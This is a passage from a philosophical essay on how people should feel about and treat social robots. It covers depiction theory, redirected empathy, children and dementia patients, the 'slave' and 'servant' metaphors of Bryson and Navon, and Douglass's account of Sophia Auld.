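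The theory also allows people's feelings to be real. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer mention students who felt real sadness and cried while watching a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, although the story was fictional. Some owners of Aibo robot dogs wrote that they cared about the dog "as a pal" or counted it as part of the family. Clark and Fischer think many such feelings come from being immersed in what the robot depicts.

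Many other researchers disagreed. Eng, Chi and Gray objected that people see robots as real social agents, especially when they interact with them. Clark and Fischer replied that seeing something *as* a real agent implies that it isn't one. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about what people take the robot to be. A walker who sees a stick as a snake, for example, briefly thinks it is one.

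Friedman and Tasimi suggested that people might see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and little moral worth. Beth's behaviour fits this explanation just as well, since she may have thought of the robot as someone but seen no need to be polite to it.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, raised a different problem, that social robots conflate the character with the prop. When Kermit talks, a puppeteer chooses the words, and anyone who thinks about it can tell the character from the prop. A robot's own machinery produces its replies, so the two are harder to separate. *Who's there?* (2023), a commentary by Healey and others, questioned whether robots are special, since people also depict social roles when they deal with each other. A waiter, for example, plays a part. But unlike a robot, he also has feelings of his own, which is the difference that matters for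 what people owe him.

Petersen and Almor argued that anthropomorphism explains people's behaviour towards robots better than depiction does. Drivers beg or scold a car that won't start, although a car doesn't depict anybody. Clark and Fischer replied that drivers can project whatever they like onto a car, whereas people try to interpret a robot as its makers intended. Whoever is right, the example helps defenders of the tool view, because drivers plead with a car without believing it can hear them. People can therefore combine feeling with disbelief even when there is no character to imagine.

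The reply is no weaker if some of the feelings are involuntary. Reeves pointed out that viewers of an IMAX film feel their stomachs rise when the camera flies over a ridge, whatever they are thinking. Clark and Fischer accept this, but the viewers still know they are sitting in a cinema.

### Redirecting empathy to people

The theologian Jordan Wales, as Navon reports, proposes that anyone who feels empathy for a robot should redirect that empathy to the unknown people whose interactions "sculpted the persuasive personality of this instrument". Augustine similarly taught that someone who takes joy in another person should refer that joy to God, who created the person. Under Wales's proposal, an owner could let herself feel empathy without treating the robot as human. Wales compares this to thinking of the baker while eating a cookie.

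Navon considers it utterly impractical. Even in religion, he says, only the truly devout manage to redirect their feelings like this. He thinks trying to think about a child's parents while talking to the child is a better comparison than the baker.

Wales is right that a lively robot holds people's attention more than a cookie does. But the child deserves attention for her own sake, so it would be odd to keep thinking of her parents, whereas an owner whose mind wanders from her robot neglects nobody. The owner also doesn't have to redirect her feeling constantly. People say grace once before a meal, not at every mouthful, and Wales himself suggests redirecting the feeling on second thought.

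A bigger difficulty is that the feeling may not make sense when directed at the people behind the robot. If a robot uses a language model trained on what people have written, its kind remarks come partly from kind people, and an owner could reasonably feel grateful to them. But when Nao begged not to be switched off, experimenters had scripted the plea, and they were in no danger, so it makes no sense to pity them. Wales's proposal therefore suits affection better than pity, and the corruption argument is mainly about pity. Sparrow's idea that a wince at a kicked robot dog may express concern for real dogs accounts for pity better, because real dogs can suffer.

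### A child, a person with dementia and a lonely adult

Bryson hopes that "most healthy adult citizens" will manage to feel for a robot while knowing it is a machine, but many people who use companion robots are not healthy adults.

Young children can pretend, and Clark and Fischer note that they start to use depictions in conversation at about 18 months. But a child can't decide when a robot is sad the way she can with a teddy bear. Haber and Corriveau, two of Clark and Fischer's critics, hold that children treat robots much as they treat other sources of information, and not simply as depictions.

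A five-year-old who pities a crying robot may think it is unhappy, even if she knows it is a machine. If her father tells her to ignore it, she will practise ignoring what she takes to be real distress, which is what critics of the tool view fear. He would do better to let her comfort it until she understands why she needn't. Parents can also make the opposite mistake of insisting too much on kindness to robots. In 2004 the ethicist Peter Danielson told The Christian Science Monitor that putting a robotic kitten in a microwave would be foolish but not morally forbidden. He warned that if adults insist on treating a plastic kitten better than a pig, which is sentient, a technically minded child will say "That's stupid" and they will lose their moral authority with that child.

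Ageless Innovation makes a robot cat for people with dementia. It is meant to calm them, keep them company and give them something to care for, according to Nautilus' *I Bought a Robot Cat for My Rabbit*. Rodogno's account is about people who imagine without believing, so it doesn't describe someone who takes the robot for a living cat. She also can't switch between the character and the machine the way Beth did.

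She is unlikely to become callous, because she acts on her feelings. The risk is that she will act on the mistaken belief that the cat is alive, perhaps by saving her dinner for it or grieving when its battery runs out. Her carers have to treat the cat as a tool on her behalf, which can mean making sure she eats her own dinner and changing the battery when she isn't looking. Sparrow's complaint about delusion fits her case best, but a duty to see the world accurately can hardly apply to someone who can no longer do so. His complaint may still trouble the people who gave her the cat.

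A lonely adult with a robot dog may know perfectly well that it is a machine. One Aibo owner wrote that the dog always made him feel better "when things aren't so great", which doesn't mean he mistook it for a living animal. But someone who knows his dog is a machine may still neglect his friends for it. Novels can have the same effect, but a robot dog can also whine when its owner is about to leave. Although Rodogno sees nothing sentimental in caring for a robot pet, he worries that widespread use of "ersatz companionship" could lead people to lose valuable ways of living that help make them who they are.

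If this man has a friend to visit, he should go, and he may have to walk past a whining robot to do it.

### When sympathy gets in the way

An owner who leaves his robot whining, or switches it off while it pleads, acts against what he feels. Theatre is a closer comparison here than novels, because a reader never has to do anything to Anna. Clark and Fischer observe that the audience at *Hamlet* is shocked when Hamlet stabs Polonius, and that people who saw a real stabbing would intervene or call for help. In the theatre they stay in their seats. Clark admits that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters on television.

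Audience members still feel, but they don't act on the feeling. The owner can likewise feel sorry for the robot and still press the switch. This differs from what Cameron and Payne asked of their participants, who had to suppress the compassion itself.

But the audience only watches Polonius being stabbed, whereas the owner silences the robot himself. He is more like the actor who plays Hamlet and "kills" a colleague every night for months. Few people worry that this will make the actor violent. The actor knows that his colleague will be back tomorrow, and the robot will be back in the morning too. The comparison is imperfect, because the actor's colleague has agreed to the scene and both actors are trying to make it look terrible, while the owner just wants some quiet.

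Quick would say the owner has already gone wrong by this point. He argues that empathising with a robot means experiencing it as something that has experiences, and that anything a person experiences this way is due at least minimal moral consideration, whether or not it really has experiences. He borrows the philosopher Max Scheler's idea that a brutal person senses what others are feeling and disregards it. Someone who sees a human being as a log of wood isn't brutal in this sense, though Quick would condemn him for dehumanising a person. It follows that an owner does wrong if he feels a pang about switching off his robot and carries on, but not if he never felt anything for it.

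That result is strange, since the second owner seems kinder. Quick's argument would also imply that we owe something to fictional characters. A reader may vividly experience Anna Karenina as suffering, but he owes her nothing. Scheler was writing about disregard for other people's experience, and a robot that feels nothing has no experience to disregard. Quick is right that the owner's feeling is genuine, but people can have genuine feelings about things that aren't so.

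The feeling may still be worth a moment's attention before the owner acts against it. A cry can mean the robot has a fault or has trapped somebody's fingers, or it may come from the neighbour's puppy. Once he has ruled these out, he can go ahead without dismissing the pang as stupid. He could also turn the sound off first, much as people cover their eyes during a horror film.

Someone who has to switch off only one robot can easily feel for it while knowing it is a machine. A technician who resets forty pleading robots a day can't pause over each of them. She will probably stop noticing the pleas or learn to push the feeling aside, and then it matters whether the habit carries over to the people she lives with.

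## Ownership, mastery and considerate use

Some philosophers think that someone who gets used to complete obedience from a humanlike machine may begin to expect it from people. A robot might, for example, fetch its owner's slippers, agree with his opinions and go quiet when he tells it to. These philosophers see a risk even if the owner has never wanted to hit the robot and has no pity to suppress because it never cries or pleads.

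This worry applies even to an owner who feels nothing for his robot, provided he likes being obeyed, whereas the corruption argument depends on people overriding their empathy. It is also more relevant to ordinary use than worries about cruelty are, since people buy household robots to give them orders.

### Recognition and entitlement

Cappuccio and colleagues begin by asking why a robot would affect its owner's character more than his car does, a question that any argument about robots and character has to answer. They rely on social recognition theory, which holds that people form their sense of who they are partly from how others treat them. A man comes to see himself as a father or an employee because other people treat him as one, and he learns from their approval which of his traits to strengthen.

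A social robot can't recognise anyone in this sense, but its designers make it respond to its owner in ways he will take as social. A car obeys its driver without responding to him in this way. The owner's responses to the robot are real, and he brings to this one-sided relationship the habits he uses with people, so Cappuccio and colleagues think the relationship can train the same virtues and vices.

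Cappuccio and colleagues suspect that a robot's obedience would corrupt its owner mainly by making him feel entitled. People in authority usually have to earn their position and answer for how they use it. A head nurse, for example, has years of training, and her staff can complain about her. But anyone who can pay for a robot becomes its master, however unfit, and the manufacturer may have programmed it to ignore his rudeness. They fear that he will come to expect everyone to serve him without question, and at worst will excuse or copy the abuse of living creatures.

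Cappuccio and colleagues argue that knowing a robot is only a machine may not protect its owner's character, because people form much of their character through habit, without reflection. Some habits do persist despite what a person knows. A driver who changes to an automatic car keeps reaching for a clutch that he knows isn't there. But that habit carries over because the two cars are similar, and he doesn't reach for a clutch at his desk. We don't know whether ordering a robot about is similar enough to asking a colleague for help for the habit to spread, and Cappuccio and colleagues concede that the evidence is sparse.

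One of their examples narrows the worry. They imagine a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots or kick new ones to test their balance. They don't blame him for refusing to empathise with the machines, because he has never had a social relationship with them. They contrast him with a child who must part with a beloved robot dog, and say the parents should be gentle and perhaps hold a funeral.

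But an owner who consistently regards his robot as a tool seems to be in the same position as the worker. Giving it orders makes him feel no more important than setting his dishwasher does. The owner at risk half believes the robot is somebody and enjoys having somebody obey him. Cappuccio and colleagues could reply that a robot in the house will draw its owner into a relationship whatever he thinks of it. That is probably true of many people, but it would mean that the tool view is hard to maintain, not that it corrupts those who hold it.

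### Humanlike but owned

Designers make social robots humanlike so that people will treat them as companions, but companies sell them as products that buyers can order about and throw away. Cappuccio and colleagues, who credit Sparrow with identifying the problem, call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox. They define slavery as owning an intelligent, autonomous agent and using it as an instrument. They expect robots to seem more like slaves as the technology improves.

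The seller of a social robot encourages the buyer both to care about it and to regard it as disposable, and these attitudes conflict. Owning something that looks like a person is not contradictory in itself, since shops own mannequins.

Cappuccio and colleagues consider two solutions and are satisfied with neither. The first is to make robots less humanlike, which they think would defeat the purpose of a companion. The second is for owners to learn to care more about their robots, but owners might then become too attached to use them properly, and caring more about a robot they still owned could make the conflict worse. Cappuccio and colleagues leave the solution to later work. In the meantime, they prefer good examples to bans, and suggest guidelines for designers, codes of conduct for workplaces and better portrayals of robots in films.

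### The dispute over the word "slave"

The comparison between machines and slaves is much older than robots. In a passage of the *Politics* that Navon quotes, Aristotle wrote that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, which means forced labour.

Bryson used "slaves" to mean only servants that people own. She mentions the African slave trade and observes that people are cruellest when they can dehumanise those in their power and so lose empathy for them. But she thought dehumanising was wrong only when done to human beings. Human servants deserve to pursue their own goals, and employers can easily exploit them. Robots appealed to her because they could do a servant's work without anyone having to be a servant.

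Bryson later regretted the word "slave". In a blog post that she updated in 2016 and 2021, she explains that she had assumed everyone agreed humans can't be slaves, and so expected readers to see that a robot she called a slave could not be a person. She came to realise that "you cannot use the term 'slave' without invoking its human history", and dropped the line from her talks. She adds that electrical engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for parts of a system, and have since begun to reconsider the terms.

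Birhane and van Dijk agree with Bryson that human welfare comes first, but in *Robot Rights?* they object that her word "slave" makes robots seem more human. A robot can't be dehumanised because it was never human, and calling it a slave classes it among the beings that people can enslave.

Birhane and van Dijk support this with Milgram's obedience experiments. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers believed they had done real harm, and one later checked the death notices in the local paper. By analogy, Birhane and van Dijk argue, people who treat robots as slaves would make themselves slave owners, even though the robot suffers no injustice. The analogy is weak because Milgram had deceived his volunteers, whereas Bryson's readers know that there is no victim, and she chose the word "slave" to make that clear. Birhane and van Dijk make a stronger argument when they add that a society might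 reject the practice simply because it doesn't make people better, though this is a prediction about character and needs evidence.

Gregory Jerome Hampton, whom Navon discusses, argues that people want robots for the same reason they wanted slaves, to get cheap labour with human intelligence and dexterity. He fears that robot slaves will encourage racism. Navon replies that a robot has no will to subdue, and that Hampton gives no support for his prediction. Wanting cheap labour can't be what made slavery wrong, since people who buy washing machines want it too. Hampton's fear is more plausible if companies make their robots look like members of a particular race, as with the black robot butler in Sparrow's example. Navon accepts that mistreating such robots could spread prejudice.

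Coeckelbergh draws on the German philosopher Hegel, who thought that masters come to depend on their slaves and lose touch with the world. He expects the same to happen to people who own robots. Navon grants that it might, but says that any automation would do this, whatever people called the machines. He is right, since some drivers can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, though they never thought of it as a slave.

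### Navon's virtuous servant owner

Navon defends the metaphor, though he admits his position is very unpopular. He proposes that people regard a social robot as a servant they own, but treat it as a virtuous person would treat a human servant. This is a form of considerate use, which means using a robot as a tool while observing norms of courtesy and restraint. He wants to rule out robots as companions altogether.

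His model is the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who set out how to treat slaves in his code of Jewish law. The law let an owner work a non-Israelite slave relentlessly, but Maimonides wrote that virtue and wisdom require more. The owner should share every dish with the slave, and the sages of old fed their slaves before their own meals. He should not disgrace the slave by hand or by word, or scream at him constantly, but should speak calmly and listen to his complaints. An older rule in the Talmud was much less demanding. *The Treatment of Non-Israelite Slaves From Moses to Moses* quotes it as the rabbi Samuel's reading of the biblical law, "I gave them to you for work, but not for humiliation".

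Some of Maimonides' reasons, such as God having formed master and slave alike in the womb, apply only to human beings. Others concern the master, who should imitate God's mercy and will receive mercy if he is merciful. Navon relies on the reasons about the master because they don't require the servant to have any worth of its own. He even wonders whether a psalm Maimonides quotes, in which God's mercies are over all "His works", might cover humanoid robots.

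Navon then adapts the rules to robots, dropping those about food. The owner should say "please" and "thank you", and should not raise his voice in anger or hit the robot. He must also listen to its complaints, so the builder has to program the robot to make some.

Navon's second source is a passage in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:284). Kant says that servants belong to the head of a household by a right "like a right to a thing", but that the head "can never behave as if he owned them". Navon concludes that someone can have a servant without damaging his own character, provided he treats the servant as a human being.

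But an employer must not treat Kant's servants as property because they are people who agree to serve and are free to leave, whereas a robot is its owner's property. *Who Is the Caregiver in Kant's Theory of Labour?* explains that, for Kant, domestic servants need a special contract to protect them from abuse because they put their whole person, body and mind, at the service of a household. A robot has no person to put at anyone's service. It is also unclear whether Kant's servants offer a clean alternative to slavery, since Pascoe, in *Kant's Theory of Labour*, finds close links between slavery and domestic labour in Kant's political thought. Navon would do better to rely on Kant's remarks about the old dog, which at least concern how cruelty affects the person who is cruel.

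### What happened to Sophia Auld

Navon also has to deal with evidence that mastery corrupts even kind people. His example comes from the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland and escaped. As a boy, Douglass was sent to Baltimore to live with Sophia Auld and her husband, Hugh. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845), he wrote that slavery "proved as injurious to her as it did to me". By his account, Sophia had never had a slave under her control before. She was kind to him at first, seemed disturbed when he cringed, and began to teach him to read. Hugh told her to stop, because teaching a slave was unlawful and unsafe. She obeyed, and in time became fiercer than he was. Douglass remembered her rushing at him in a fury to snatch away a newspaper.

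Navon argues that the slave owner was harmed by accepting that she must treat a slave as less than human and keep him down by force. An owner never needs force to control an obedient machine, and one who follows Maimonides' rules doesn't treat his servant as less than human, so owning a robot need not cause the same harm.

Douglass's account supports this in part, since he says that Auld's first step downwards was to stop teaching him. But he also blames the power itself, writing that "the fatal poison of irresponsible power" was already in her hands while she was still kind. By "irresponsible" he means that she answered to nobody for how she used it. This is close to what Cappuccio and colleagues fear. Auld's case is also awkward for Navon, because she began with the manners he recommends and they didn't protect her.

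Her story doesn't fully support Cappuccio and colleagues' argument either. They suggest that robots might corrupt their owners more than human slaves did, because a human slave makes the master feel questioned. But Auld became angrier when Douglass showed that he had a mind of his own. She was afraid of losing control over someone who had every reason to resist, and the owner of an obedient robot has no such fear. The effect of slavery on slaveholders is therefore poor evidence of whether robots will corrupt their owners.

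Douglass also thought that slaves in the city suffered less cruelty than slaves on plantations, because few owners wanted a reputation for cruelty among neighbours who could hear the screams. Exceptions included a woman across the street from him who whipped two girls until they bled. If disapproval restrained some owners whose cruelty was legal, it might also restrain a robot's owner, but only if someone can hear how he talks to the robot.

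### A robot that objects to abuse

Navon calls his proposal a kind of user manual. He knows that some owners will ignore it, so he wants robots to complain. If an owner screams insults, the robot should object calmly, give its reasons and refuse to comply. Navon thinks this also answers Birhane and van Dijk. He argues that a slave would cower, so a man whose robot stands up to him can't be a slave owner.

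Resistance doesn't end ownership. Frederick Douglass was still a slave while he kept learning to read without Auld's knowledge, trading bread for lessons from white boys he met in the street. A robot's owner can always switch it off, even if it resists.

A robot that objects is a better answer to the worry about entitlement, because its approval depends on how its owner behaves. The prisoner's dilemma experiments offer a little support for this, since a bot that met each refusal to cooperate with its own refusal left people more cooperative for a while.

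The rule about refusing needs an exception. Suppose a man with a bad back swears at the robot that is lifting him out of bed. If it stops, it leaves him stuck and in pain, so the builder should let it object to the swearing but still lift him. If the robot says he is hurting its feelings, it makes a false claim and plays on his pity. It could truthfully say instead that his daughter is in the next room and can hear him.

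Even a well-designed objection makes the robot seem more like a person, since people associate standing up for oneself with self-respect. The feature that protects the owner's manners therefore works against Navon's other aim of keeping the owner aware that the robot is a machine. Many buyers would presumably also prefer a robot that never scolds them.

### Whether the servant label helps

Navon relies on the label "slave" to keep owners aware of what the robot is. An owner who began to think he had a real relationship with his robot would have to admit that he was a slaveholder. He would find that idea repugnant, and so would remember that there is nobody there to have a relationship with.

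This depends on the label being repugnant. Navon says this about "slave", but recommends "servant" because it is less polarising. Few people are horrified by the idea of employing a servant, so the milder word loses most of the effect he wanted. It is also unclear how many owners need reminding, since people like Lila's owner already know what they own.

He wants owners to reason, "I own this, and it would be wrong to own a person, so this isn't a person." That reasoning is also risky. Slaveholders could use the same argument to quiet their consciences. The conclusion is true of today's robots, but not because someone owns them. If engineers ever built a robot that could feel, an owner used to this reasoning would be slow to notice. It is safer to argue that people may own a robot because it feels nothing.

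The label might also give people practice in the domination that critics fear. Navon himself quotes L. F. Miller's warning that people who set themselves up as masters grow more used to disregarding everything but their own will. Someone who thinks of his robot as a servant is its master whenever he speaks to it, even if he says "please". Maimonides' rules made masters gentler, but they were still masters, and the same code, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Slaves*, allows an owner to keep such a slave in service forever.

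Bryson suggested that people who dislike the idea of having a servant at home could instead think of the robot as an extension of themselves, since its only goals come from them. People don't dominate their own hands, so if the danger lies in enjoying mastery over somebody, this version of the tool view avoids it better than Navon's does, provided that people can see a talking machine with a face as part of themselves. Researchers could test this by giving people the same robot with manuals that describe it as a servant, a tool or an extension of the user, and then comparing how they speak to it and to one another.

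### What courtesy to a robot is worth

If Sparrow is right, kindness to a robot is not a virtue, because a wise person knows that the robot can't benefit. But Navon's rules of courtesy are not all about kindness, so some may still have value beyond practice for dealing with people.

The rules against shouting and hitting are about anger. Aristotle counted good temper as a virtue in its own right, and a person can keep his temper whether or not anyone benefits. An owner who takes a breath and fetches a broom when the robot drops a dish shows self-control without mistaking what the robot is. Sparrow's argument gives no reason to deny him credit for that.

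Saying "thank you" to a robot is harder to defend. People thank someone for choosing to help them, and the robot had no choice. The words may still be worth saying for others in the room, such as a child who is learning when to say them or a guest who dislikes hearing barked orders. Birhane and van Dijk give respect for the makers of artefacts as a reason to look after them. That is a good reason to handle a robot with care, but not a reason to thank it, since its makers won't hear the thanks.

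Courtesy may also be valuable as a habit, though nobody has shown how much, and the ChatGPT experiment did not settle whether praise did any good. Being polite takes almost no effort, but it has a drawback for those who share Navon's fears, because an owner who talks to his robot as he talks to people may find it easier to think of it as a person. He has good reason to restrain his temper with a robot, but whether he says "please" to it can be left to him. Parents of small children have more reason than most to say it.

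### Whether this is still a tool view

Navon mostly holds a tool view, judged by the four claims people may be making when they call a robot a tool. He accepts that the robot has no mind and that nobody owes it anything for its own sake. He denies that people may treat it however they like, but Bryson denies this too.

Navon is less clear about how people should think of the robot. He calls it the owner's property and instrument, yet also tells the owner to treat it "as an end". In Kant's ethics an end has worth of its own, so if robots were ends, people would owe them something. Navon can't mean this literally, because he says the moral demands come from the relationship's effect on the owner, not from the robot's status. He must mean that the owner should think of the robot as a tool but, within limits, behave as if it were more.

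Bryson's common decency applies to any artefact, while Navon's courtesies, such as saying thank you, apply only to artefacts that act like people. In practice the difference is small. An owner who followed either view would not hit the robot and would switch it off at bedtime, though one who followed Navon might say good night to it first.
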